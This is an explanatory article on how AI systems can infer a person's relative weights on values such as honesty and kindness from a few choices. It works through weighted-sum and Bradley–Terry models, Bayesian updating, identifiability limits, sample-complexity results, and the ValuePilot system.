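# Inferring a Person's Value Weights from a Few Judgements

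## What is being inferred when a system learns someone's values?

Inferring value weights means using a person's answers about what to do to estimate how much they care about each of several values when those values conflict. It is part of research on value alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in keeping with human values, and it draws on the psychology of values and the statistics of choice. It matters most for systems that act on behalf of one person, such as an assistant that writes someone's messages or plans their journeys. Most people care about honesty, kindness, safety and fairness to some degree, but they disagree about which should take priority when these values conflict, so a list of values is not enough to determine what a given person would want done.

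Suppose a friend sends Ruth a bad poem and asks what she thinks of it. Ruth's assistant, drafting her reply, can say that the poem doesn't work, or it can praise the effort and avoid commenting on the poem's quality. Ruth would want the first reply. Karim, with the same friend and the same poem, would want the second. Karim dislikes misleading his friends and Ruth dislikes hurting hers, so both value honesty and kindness, but Ruth gives more weight to honesty and Karim to kindness.

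### The weighted sum

A *value dimension* is something a person may care about, here honesty or kindness, on which actions can be scored. An *action score* is a number for how far an action serves or violates a value dimension, before applying anyone's weights. *Value weights* are numbers for how much each dimension counts for one person when values conflict. A *judgement* is a person's choice between two actions, or their rating or ranking of actions. The system observes judgements and has to infer the weights from them.

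The usual link between them is a weighted sum. For an action a and k value dimensions,

u(a) = w1·s1(a) + w2·s2(a) + ... + wk·sk(a),

where s1(a) is the action's score on the first dimension, w1 is the person's weight for that dimension, and u(a) is how good the action is by that person's lights. With some invented scores for the two replies:

| Draft reply | Honesty score | Kindness score | Total for Ruth (weights 0.6 and 0.4) | Total for Karim (weights 0.3 and 0.7) |
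|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Kind evasion | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

If the two weights add up to one, anybody whose honesty weight is above about 0.45 would choose the plain verdict. That includes someone who cares slightly more about kindness, with a weight of 0.52 for kindness and 0.48 for honesty. One judgement therefore limits what the weights could be, but it doesn't determine them exactly or even show which value matters more to the person.

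It is also not enough to know the order of a person's values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver with two routes and two values, efficiency and sustainability. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets a total of −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway, and so takes the highway, although it is slower. If efficiency has three times the weight, the totals are −7.4 for the city route and −7.5 for the highway, so the driver takes the city route. Both drivers rank efficiency first, but they choose different routes. The example also shows that a weight has meaning only relative to the scale of the scores, since anyone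 who measured time in different units would need a different weight to get the same choices.

The poem comes from an experiment in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020). The researchers told 202 participants how good a speaker privately thought a poem or other effort was, from zero to three hearts, and whether the speaker was trying to inform, be kind, or both. Participants then picked what the speaker would say, from "terrible" to "amazing" or the negation of any of these. With two dimensions in the sum, information and kindness, the fitted weights were 0.82 and 0.18 for speakers told to inform, 0.39 and 0.61 for speakers told to be kind, and 0.54 and 0.46 for those told to do both. So fitting the sum to people's choices can reveal a change of priorities. However, the researchers fitted one set of weights per goal across all participants,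 so the result doesn't show whether each participant has stable weights of their own.

### What the sum takes for granted

Anyone who uses the formula accepts that its list of dimensions is complete, and each weight depends on what else is on that list. Yoon and colleagues suspected that speakers in the same experiment also wanted to *look* honest and kind, so they added this as a third dimension. For speakers with both goals, the weights became 0.36 for information, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for self-presentation. Information had weighed about as much as kindness before the change, but now weighed about three times as much on the same answers. The larger model was also better supported, by a factor of at least 50,000 on a measure that penalises needless flexibility, and only it reproduced people's strong liking for "not terrible" as a comment on a terrible poem.

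The formula also needs scores on which people agree. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people understand each value in the same way, but they acknowledge that this assumption can fail. One person may take fairness to mean balanced give and take, while another takes it to mean an equal split of the work. Similarly, a third user might think evasions are unkind because friends find out about them. She would pick the plain verdict out of kindness, but a system using the scores in the table would infer that she gives honesty a heavy weight.

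A weighted sum is also compensatory, meaning that enough of one value always makes up for the loss of another, so every comparison has an answer, even if it is a tie. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives the example of a runaway trolley that will hit either a thousand strangers or one's mother. A person may have no answer she would stand by, and any answer a questionnaire forces from her may be arbitrary. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common scale settles how much of one is worth how much of the other, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that a utility function rules this out from the start. Choices rarely distinguish incommensurable values from equally good options or plain uncertainty, as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out, so estimation can give the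 same weights to a person who is torn and a person who is indifferent.

Some concerns are about several actions taken together. A manager may want her assistant to spread criticism evenly over her team. Whether a sharp comment to one colleague is acceptable then depends on what the others received, and a score for that comment alone cannot express this. Flanigan and Si prove that judgements about one case at a time can miss the strongest concerns of this kind, with nothing in the data to show that they were missed. Finally, the formula assumes that a person's weights are the same in every situation, which has to be tested with evidence.

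Despite the many objections to the weighted sum, nearly everyone uses it, mostly because it is compact. Ten dimensions need only nine numbers, since only the ratios between the weights matter, and those numbers can be used to judge actions that nobody has asked about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who are among the sharper critics of utility functions, grant that any practical replacement must also be compact. The same form appears in work on language models. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) multiplies features of a response by coefficients that differ from person to person, and *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes several recent methods as shared factors with user-specific coefficients. The factors in such methods need not have names, so a system can predict what Karim will choose without giving anyone a way to see that kindness was the reason.

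### Preferences, values and weights

Ruth's wish for the plain verdict over the evasion is a preference, because it ranks two options. Honesty is a value, and it explains this preference and many others, such as her dislike of padded CVs and her habit of correcting bills that undercharge her. How much weight she gives honesty against kindness is a further fact about her, and it shows only when the more honest option is the less kind one. If one reply were both more honest and kinder, Ruth and Karim would both choose it, and a system could learn nothing from the choice about how they differ.

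People can hold the same preference for different reasons, so a preference alone may not reveal a person's values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) compared open-ended answers from different participants and searched for pairs with nearly the same conclusion but different value priorities, which the participants had marked themselves. In one pair, both people wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the one from Singapore stressed the accuracy and verifiability of information, while the other had different priorities. A system could serve the two identically on this question but might not be able to on the next. This is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that without knowing a person's reasons, one is unlikely to extend their preferences to new options in ways they would endorse.

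Knowing a person's values helps predict their choices in new cases, at least in principle. In a check for the *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), participants learned which of two values a user preferred and then guessed the user's choice in an unfamiliar task. They gave the expected answer in 182 of 200 trials. This shows that people can recognise which option embodies a value. The users were hypothetical, so the result is not evidence that real users stick to their values from task to task.

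Choices can also mislead about values for more ordinary reasons. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) recalls the old finding that people often act against their stated preferences, sometimes because circumstances constrain them. For example, someone may take the slow bus because she cannot afford a taxi, so her choice reflects her budget and not necessarily her values.

Alignment research has mostly not distinguished between these things. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 widely cited papers published up to 2024 and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The first figure is fairly uncertain, since pairs of readers agreed on that question only about three-quarters of the time, compared with about 86% for the second.

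### Schwartz's ten values

Estimating someone's value weights requires a set of values to weight. The usual source is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which he summarises in *Understanding values* (2022). Schwartz identifies ten broad values that he thinks are likely to be universal: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as conformity and tradition, tend to favour the same actions, and values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, tend to conflict.

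Two of the features that Schwartz ascribes to all values together closely resemble the weighted sum. People order their values by importance, and the trade-off among the relevant values guides what they do. He adds that people are seldom aware of their values until an action has conflicting implications for two they cherish, which is a reason to ask people about conflicts as well as about what matters to them.

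These ten broad values do not suit every purpose, and the list does not name honesty. *ValuePilot* (2025) uses six others: curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness. Its questionnaire asks people to rate the importance of each from 0 to 1 and to rank possible actions in 11 scenarios. It therefore collects both the weights people say they give these values and the judgements from which a system might infer those weights.

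### Why standard training loses the person

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way of fitting language models to human wishes. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people's reactions define the training objective, whereas in older methods a designer wrote it down in advance. Typically, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, which gives every response a score, to all the comparisons together. They nearly always model the annotators' choices with Bradley–Terry, in which the higher-scoring response is more likely to be preferred as the gap in scores grows. The reward model is a *pooled model*, a single model of everybody's judgements that treats all people alike because it has no input for who made each comparison.

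Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, and they proved that a pooled model responds to it by ranking options by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to the average probability that an option beats the alternatives. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of them from well-off families, that learns whether to mention a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off, and mentioning the grant makes the answer one point less useful to each of them and ten points more useful to each of the others. Mentioning it then raises average usefulness by 1.2 points. But if every user simply picks the more useful answer, the data don't record how much more useful it was, so the grant wins one comparison in five and the pooled model learns to leave it out.

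A better average would not help a personal assistant much. If six annotators in ten are like Ruth, an assistant using a pooled model will send Karim's friend the plain verdict every time. *PEBS* (2026) notes that the average rater fitted by such a model does not correspond to any individual annotator. Developers often let annotators differ, but only in reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a version in which each annotator has one number for how closely their choices track a reward that all of them share. If most annotators are like Ruth, Karim would tend to get a low reliability score, even though he judges carefully by his own values.

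There is too little data for the obvious remedy, a separate model for each person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) notes that each user provides only a few comparisons, so a model trained on those alone overfits (it learns the accidents of a handful of answers), while a shared model misses how the person differs from others. Collecting more comparisons is hard because answering takes time and people tire and grow careless, and a new user has not answered anything yet. Ten value dimensions make 45 pairs that could conflict, so a questionnaire with one question on each pair would be about four times as long as *ValuePilot*'s.

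### How to tell whether the weights are right

We can check Ruth's estimated weights by testing whether they predict her judgements, since we can't look up her true weights to compare. *Held-out accuracy* is the share of a person's judgements that a system predicts correctly, counting only judgements it did not use to estimate the weights.

A method has learned something about one person only to the extent that it beats a pooled prediction on the same questions. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 200 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire, and had the models predict 39 others. In the simpler version of the task, GPT-4o, a leading model of that year, scored 54.8% with no information about the person, 60.6% with 50 of the person's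 answers and 63.5% with 200. Even its best score was below the 65.0% achieved by predicting the majority's answer for everyone. Copying the majority among the most similar respondents scored 73.7%.

Held-out questions usually resemble the ones a system has already seen, so the system can predict the answers by relying on an accidental pattern. If the honest replies in Ruth's examples also happened to be the short ones, a system could predict her judgements well by assuming she prefers short replies. In a *new-situation test*, the system estimates the weights in one kind of situation, such as replies about poems, and predicts judgements in another, such as decisions about a job reference, where the accidental pattern no longer holds.

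It also matters who answers. Many studies replace people with simulated respondents because these cost little and don't get tired. A *formula-based simulator* has known weights and answers according to a choice model. A *role-play simulator* is a language model instructed to answer as a described person would.

With a formula-based simulator, researchers can compare the estimated weights with the true ones, which is impossible with Ruth. But the simulated respondents satisfy the formula's assumptions by design. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method only on simulated agents, and they leave to future work how well it represents human deliberation. Role-play simulators may instead overreact to their instructions. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fitted the weighted sum from the poem experiment to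 several language models from early 2025. When told to be informative or kind, the models shifted their weights in the expected direction, but further than people do when given the same goals.

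## How do a few judgements narrow down a person's weights?

Ruth gives honesty more weight than kindness, but on a tired evening she might still send the kind evasion. A system therefore can't treat one answer as proof that the reply she chose has the higher weighted sum. It needs a *choice model*, a formula for the probability of each answer given a person's weights. If w is the list of weights, and s(a) and s(b) are the scores of two actions, the Bradley–Terry formula is

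P(a over b) = 1/(1 + exp(−w·(s(a) − s(b)))).

Here w·(s(a) − s(b)) is the gap between the two weighted sums. With no gap, the probability is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 for a gap of 1, 0.88 for a gap of 2 and 0.98 for a gap of 4.

In this model the size of the weights matters as well as their ratio, because larger weights describe someone who chooses more consistently. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, Ruth's totals for the two replies about the poem differed by only 0.16, so the model predicts she would choose the plain verdict 54% of the time. Weights of 6 and 4 have the same ratio but raise this to 83%.

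Bayes' rule turns answers into beliefs about the weights. The system starts with a *prior*, which gives each possible set of weights a probability before the person has answered anything. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each set by the probability of that answer under those weights, then rescales so that the total is one. The result is the posterior:

P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × ...

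Multiplying in this way assumes that one answer doesn't influence the next, except through the weights behind both.

### Two answers from Ruth

Suppose the assistant considers only three possibilities for Ruth's weights on honesty and kindness, (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), and treats them as equally likely. It shows her two replies about the poem, a and b. Reply a is one unit more honest than b and one unit less kind, a score difference of (1, −1), and she picks a. Under (3, 1), the gap between the weighted sums is 3 − 1 = 2, so the probability that she picks a is 0.88. Under (2, 2), the gap is 0 and the probability is 0.5, and under (1, 3), the gap is −2 and the probability is 0.12. Dividing each probability by their sum, 1.5, gives posteriors of about 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08.

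In the next case, a magazine has just rejected her friend's poem. The plain verdict is still one unit more honest, but it is now two units less kind, so the difference is (1, −2). Ruth picks the plain verdict again.

| Weights (honesty, kindness) | Before any answer | Chance of picking a at (1, −1) | After that answer | Chance of picking a at (1, −2) | After both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
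| (3, 1) | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| (2, 2) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| (1, 3) | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The even split's probability stayed at 0.33 after the poem, but someone who cares equally about both values would rarely be so blunt when it means giving up twice as much kindness. If Ruth had picked the gentler reply after the rejection, the even split would have been the most probable at 0.55, against 0.30 for (3, 1).

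Her answer doesn't change the system's estimate when one reply is both more honest and kinder. At (1, 1), all three candidates give a gap of 4 and a probability of 0.98, so the rescaling cancels her answer out. An answer can change the estimate only if the candidates give it different probabilities, so the choice of questions matters.

The posterior reaches 0.91 after two answers largely because the list of candidates is short. If every way of dividing the total weight of 4 were equally likely at the start, the same two answers would leave a 90% range of about 0.59 to 0.98 for honesty's share of the total. The system could be confident that Ruth puts honesty first, but it would still be unsure by how much.

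### Estimating without a list of candidates

A list of candidates soon becomes unmanageable. With ten value dimensions and five possible levels for each weight, it would have almost ten million entries. One solution is to draw samples from the posterior with a random walk through the possible weights that visits each region in proportion to its probability. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) did this for Atari video games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of learned features and inferred the weights from comparisons between recorded games. They could draw 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop.

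Finding a single best estimate takes less computation. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable, but it fails when there are few answers. Any weights that value honesty more than twice as much as kindness agree with both of Ruth's choices. The two answers have a joint probability of 0.64 under (3, 1) and above 0.999 under (30, 10), so the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow and never reaches a maximum. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when this happens in large problems. Even if the answers were decided by coin toss, a finite estimate would need more than about two answers per dimension, or twenty for ten dimensions. Consistent people need to give more because some set of weights usually fits all their answers.

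The remedy is a penalty for straying from a starting guess w0. The system then maximises

Σ log P(answer | w) − (λ/2)·‖w − w0‖²,

where the last term is the squared distance between the weights and the guess, and λ sets how strongly the guess pulls. This gives the most probable weights under a bell-shaped prior centred on w0.

With only two answers, the estimate depends heavily on the starting guess, w0. With λ = 1, a guess of (2, 2) gives Ruth estimated weights of about 2.6 for honesty and 1.0 for kindness, while the common default of (0, 0) gives about 0.4 and −0.6. The negative weight would imply that she likes being unkind for its own sake. Forbidding negative weights prevents this, but it is better to start with a realistic guess based on other people's answers.

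### Ratings, rankings and demonstrations

Besides choosing between two drafts, Ruth may rate a draft, rank several, rewrite one or stop the assistant from sending it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each of these responses as a choice from a set of options. Stopping the assistant, for instance, counts as preferring what it has done so far to what it was about to do. A designer has to specify what the options were and what each would have led to. The probability of choosing option c is then exp(β·u(c)) divided by the sum of exp(β·u) over all the options, where β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model again.

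If Ruth writes the reply herself, the options are all the replies she could have written. Her demonstration therefore shows that she prefers her reply to many alternatives, whereas a comparison shows that she prefers it to only one. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a simulated task, five demonstrations ruled out more weights than five comparisons did. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out more, because they can cover options that nobody would demonstrate. Jeon and colleagues point out that the system never observes the set of options behind a demonstration and may get it wrong. If Ruth didn't think of a wording that was both honest and tactful, a system that assumes she considered and rejected it will underestimate how much she cares about kindness.

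The usual formula for rankings is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. Developers often break a ranking into pairs instead and treat each pair as a separate comparison. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that both approaches converge on the right weights, but that the full ranking formula makes better use of the data once there is a lot of it.

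People use rating scales differently, so a model of ratings has to account for how each person uses the scale. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) does this with cutpoints, the thresholds at which a person moves from one rating to the next. Suppose a draft is worth 3 to both Ruth and Karim, but Ruth calls a draft "good" when it seems worth more than 2 to her, and Karim when it seems worth more than 4 to him. With the same noise as in Bradley–Terry, Ruth will call this draft good 73% of the time and Karim 27% of the time. A system that took their ratings at face value would wrongly infer that Karim values the draft less than Ruth does.

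Once each kind of feedback has its own formula, the system can multiply the resulting probabilities as it did for two comparisons. Baur and colleagues found that learning from several kinds of feedback worked better than learning from any one kind on simulated control tasks.

### What the answers cannot settle

No number of answers can separate the overall size of a person's weights from their consistency, β, because the formula uses only the product β·w. Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. Researchers often set β to 1, as Zhu and colleagues do. The choice of β doesn't affect which reply comes out best for Ruth, but it does affect how quickly her answers narrow down the weights. With the same three candidates and the same two answers, the posterior for (3, 1) is 0.75 if β is 0.5, 0.91 if it is 1 and 0.99 if it is 2.

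The problem is worse if a person's consistency varies from question to question. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that people may split evenly between two options because the options are about equally good, or because the difference is hard to see. Ruth might care a lot about a misleading sentence buried in a fluent draft, yet often miss it. Under Bradley–Terry, her near-random choices would imply that she gives honesty little weight. Xing proves that even unlimited comparisons cannot, on their own, separate what people value from how closely they look and from habits such as favouring a familiar format.

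Uneven attention can even make the fitted model rank the options in the wrong order. In Xing's example, options A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and in each pair most answers favour the better option. But people attend ten times as closely when comparing B with C as when comparing A with C, and the model ranks B above A. If all the answers came from one set of scores, the strengths of preference around any loop of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A, would cancel out. Xing found that they don't cancel out in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, but disagreements between the voters could also cause this.

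**Dimensions that vary together** are hard to weight separately. If the more honest reply is always clearer by the same margin, Ruth's answers reveal only the sum of her weights on honesty and clarity. Weights of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) predict the same answers until she sees a reply that is honest but muddled. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the error with d dimensions and n comparisons shrinks roughly as √(d/n), but only for combinations of dimensions that vary in the data.

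This can make acting on the best estimate a poor choice. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions in which doing so has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the system collects. With a more cautious rule, which marks down actions whose value depends on poorly tested combinations, the loss shrinks towards zero. An assistant following such a rule would favour replies similar to those its user has already judged.

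**Preferences and errors of reasoning** are the hardest to tell apart. Karim keeps sending kind evasions, perhaps because he values kindness, or because he values honesty but misjudges how misleading they are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as whatever turns a person's values into actions, including any biases. They show that any values are compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Karim could value kindness and choose well, or he could hate kindness and always pick the worst option by his own standards. He could also have no values, with a planner that produces the actions we see.

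A preference for simple explanations doesn't favour the sensible one over the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could express it. By this measure, the explanation without values is nearly as short as any explanation of the same behaviour can be. The one in which Karim hates kindness is about as short as the sensible one, because it only reverses his values and his planner. The sensible explanation has to describe his particular biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this takes extra length.

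One objection is that a similar argument might show that simplicity can't justify the divisions scientists make in their explanations either, such as the one between the laws of nature and the starting conditions. Even if that is right, an assistant has a practical problem, since explanations that predict Karim's behaviour equally well can support opposite ways of helping him.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they reason. A system can use such assumptions too. Bradley–Terry already assumes that a person is more likely to choose the option that is better by their own values, which rules out the Karim who hates kindness.

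More specific assumptions about a person's biases can make their choices more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, but an over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach their favourite. A system that models this optimism can infer which reward the person prefers, which it could not infer from rational behaviour. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes earlier findings that modelling known biases can improve inferences about what people want. The benefit depends on modelling the right bias.

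Experiments can also help, because a person's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple formula for rewards that fits any behaviour perfectly but mixes the value of an action with the value of what the person expects to follow. Karim may be gentle partly because he expects criticism to end the friendship. If he became blunter when giving feedback anonymously, that would suggest he had been gentle out of this fear as well as kindness.

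This approach also has limits. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider people who learn from the results of their choices. Someone whose favourite option works 40% of the time, but who remembers half of its failures as successes, behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option works 70% of the time, so no method that uses only their choices can tell them apart. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against what they already believe, by making the chosen option fail repeatedly and seeing whether the person gives it up. The same test can miss a bias that doesn't depend on beliefs, and an assistant that used it would have to give its user bad results on purpose.

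### How many judgements it takes

Suppose the model is right and the questions cover all the dimensions. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, worked out how many answers a system then needs to estimate the relative weights to within an error ε. They assume random questions, d dimensions and a consistency of β. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number is

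- d/(β²ε²) for inconsistent people;
- d/(βε²) for moderately consistent people;
- d/ε for people who hardly ever deviate from their weights.

In all three cases, doubling the number of dimensions roughly doubles the number of answers needed. Halving the error takes four times as many answers from people who are inconsistent or moderately consistent, but only twice as many from people who are almost perfectly consistent. Among inconsistent people, someone half as consistent must answer four times as many questions.

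Because Ruth's answers are noisy, a close comparison has to be repeated many times to find out which reply she prefers. If two replies differ by 2 in their weighted sums, she picks the better one 88% of the time, and the majority of three answers is right about 96% of the time. If they differ by 0.2, she picks the better one 55% of the time, and it would take around 270 answers for the majority to be right 95% of the time. The majority figures assume that she answers independently each time, although a real person would remember the question.

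The source of the questions can matter more than their number. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) distinguish between passive learning, where the system has no control over which pairs the person compares, and active learning, where it constructs the pairs itself. They also distinguish between predicting a person's answers and recovering the weights. Without noise, a passive system can learn to predict from a number of answers that grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, but it may never recover the weights. If one option in every pair is better on every dimension, the system could predict the answers to new pairs of this kind perfectly without learning anything about the person's priorities.

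Noise in a person's answers can help. If Ruth occasionally picks a reply that is worse on every dimension, we can use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much worse that reply was from how often she slips. Ge and colleagues explain that such a specific noise model adds information to each answer. However, the estimate depends on the model's assumption about why she slips, and will be wrong if she slips because she is distracted.

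If the answers have no noise, a system that chooses its own questions can recover the weights much more directly. With two weights that add up to one, Ruth's choice at (1, −1) means her honesty weight is above 1/2, and her choice at (1, −2) means it is above 2/3. A difference of (1 − c, −c) tests whether the honesty weight is above c, so the system can keep testing the midpoint of the remaining range and halve the range with each answer. Ge and colleagues extend this to m dimensions and show that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of m·log(√m/ε) questions. With exact halving, ten dimensions and an error of 0.05 would take about 50 questions. Making the estimate ten times as accurate adds three or four questions per dimension, while a passive system would need about ten times as many answers.

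When answers are noisy, Ge and colleagues' method repeats each question and takes the majority answer, unless the vote is too close to call. The method is still provably efficient in the technical sense, but the number of answers it needs grows with 1/(p − 1/2)², where p is the chance of a correct answer when the weights are only just far enough from a tie to matter. For ten dimensions and an error of 0.05, under Bradley–Terry with weights that add up to one, p is about 0.504 and this factor is nearly 58,000. For someone ten times as consistent, it is about 580. Since p − 1/2 shrinks in proportion to ε, each halving of the error takes about four times as many answers, which removes most of the saving from the guessing game. Choosing the questions still ensures that they test every dimension, which a passive system can't guarantee. But it doesn't make people look more closely, and Xing shows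 that no choice of questions can make up for differences people fail to notice.

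## Where do the value dimensions and the scores of actions come from?

The replies in Ruth's examples came with scores for honesty and kindness, but a real assistant starts with only the text. It can pass each draft through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. However, no single number in the list represents honesty. The encoder used in *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) produces 4,096 numbers for each option.

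A system could give each of these numbers its own weight and fit the Bradley–Terry model as before. But each choice carries information about only one combination of the weights, so 20 choices would leave at least 4,076 independent combinations undetermined. A penalty that pulls the weights towards zero does produce a single estimate, but only by spreading the credit for each choice over everything that differed between the two options. If the replies Ruth picked were more honest, shorter and more formal, all three qualities get some of the credit.

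Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We would guess that the student wanted small classes, not a university whose name comes earlier in the alphabet. The formula can't be used to distinguish these explanations unless someone first removes the irrelevant differences. With ten relevant dimensions, 20 choices amount to two per dimension, which is enough to learn something about the weights, though a penalty is still needed.

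Inferring a person's value weights from a few judgements only works if people's choices depend on a few things. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined seven datasets of comparisons between responses, most of them written by chatbots. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the difference between two texts with a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. Each dataset had 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair. On average, predictions from these features improved on chance by 67% as much as a full reward model's did. So a few dimensions account for most, but not all, of what a reward model can predict.

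Many of those features are not values, however. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), after adjusting for length, responses won about 19 percentage points more often if they used headings, lists and bold type, and 31 points less often if they refused the request. A list of only values would omit formatting, so if the better-formatted responses also happened to be more honest, the estimated weight on honesty would include the effect of formatting.

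People can also only show a preference about a dimension if the options differ on it. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose annotators were given the same instructions to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the responses came from 21 different models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, which differed in content, such as how much they emphasised the environment. An annotator who cared about the environment therefore had far more opportunity to show it in Community Alignment. Using a few examples from each annotator in that dataset, Movva and colleagues fitted personal weights on selected features and improved their predictions of held-out choices.

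### A list fixed in advance

The simplest way to get a short list of values is to write it by hand. *ValuePilot* uses six values, such as safety and fairness, chosen with Schwartz's theory and Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs in mind. To get scores for a large number of actions, it had GPT-4 write household scenarios that involved particular values, suggest ten actions for each scenario, and score every action on the relevant values from −1 to +1. A hazardous action would score near −1 on safety, and an irrelevant one near 0. In a separate session, GPT-4 identified the values each scenario involved, and the developers discarded scenarios where its answer didn't match the intended values. After four people had reviewed the rest, 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 actions remained.

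The developers trained a network on this data to read a scenario and an action and predict the six scores. In a test, 66.7% of its scores were within 0.2 of the reference score, compared with 51.6% for the best of four general language models. But the reference scores came from GPT-4, and the general models had not been trained on them. The result shows that the network learned to give scores like GPT-4's for how safe or fair an action is, and users may disagree with those scores.

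To rank actions for one person, *ValuePilot* takes that person's weights from the 0-to-1 importance ratings in its questionnaire. An S-shaped formula exaggerates the differences between these ratings, so that 0.6 becomes 0.73 and 0.4 becomes 0.27. If p is the resulting weight and s is an action's score on a value, the adjusted score is

r = 0.3·(1 − | |s| − p |) + 0.7·s.

The first part is higher when the action bears on the value about as strongly as the person cares about it. The system also multiplies r by a factor between 0.5 and 0.73 that increases with the value's importance in the scenario.

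Under the formula, if someone rates safety at 0.8, raising an action's safety score from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.5 to r, but lowering it from 0 to −0.5 subtracts only 0.2. A loss of safety therefore counts less than half as much as an equal gain, which seems backwards for a person who cares a lot about safety.

The final ranking uses PROMETHEE, a method from operations research that compares every action with every other. On each value, it converts the gap between two adjusted scores into a number between 0 and 1, using the same curve as Bradley–Terry. It multiplies these numbers by the person's weights and adds them up to measure how strongly one action is preferred to the other. It then ranks each action by how strongly it is preferred to the others, on average, minus how strongly they are preferred to it. The ranking is close to what a weighted sum of the adjusted scores would give, because the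 gaps here never exceed about 1 and the curve is almost straight over that range.

The developers tested *ValuePilot* with 40 people and 11 scenarios that were not in the training data. Participants rated the six values, could revise their ratings after three practice questions, and then ranked the actions in each scenario. The system predicted the rankings from the ratings. Because participants supplied the weights themselves, the study tests whether the scores and the formula can predict rankings from known weights, and it provides no evidence about estimating weights from a few judgements. The instructions also told participants to let their stated values guide their rankings, which probably made the two agree more than they would in ordinary life.

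*ValuePilot* predicted the participant's first choice 46.1% of the time. GPT-5 did so 38.0% of the time when given the same ratings, definitions of the values and two other participants' answers as examples. Each figure has a reported uncertainty of about four points. *ValuePilot* scored 73.2% and GPT-5 scored 69.2% on the overlap between the top of the predicted ranking and the top of the participant's ranking, averaged over every depth. Two random orderings of ten actions would score 55% on average, so the overlap scores are less impressive than they sound.

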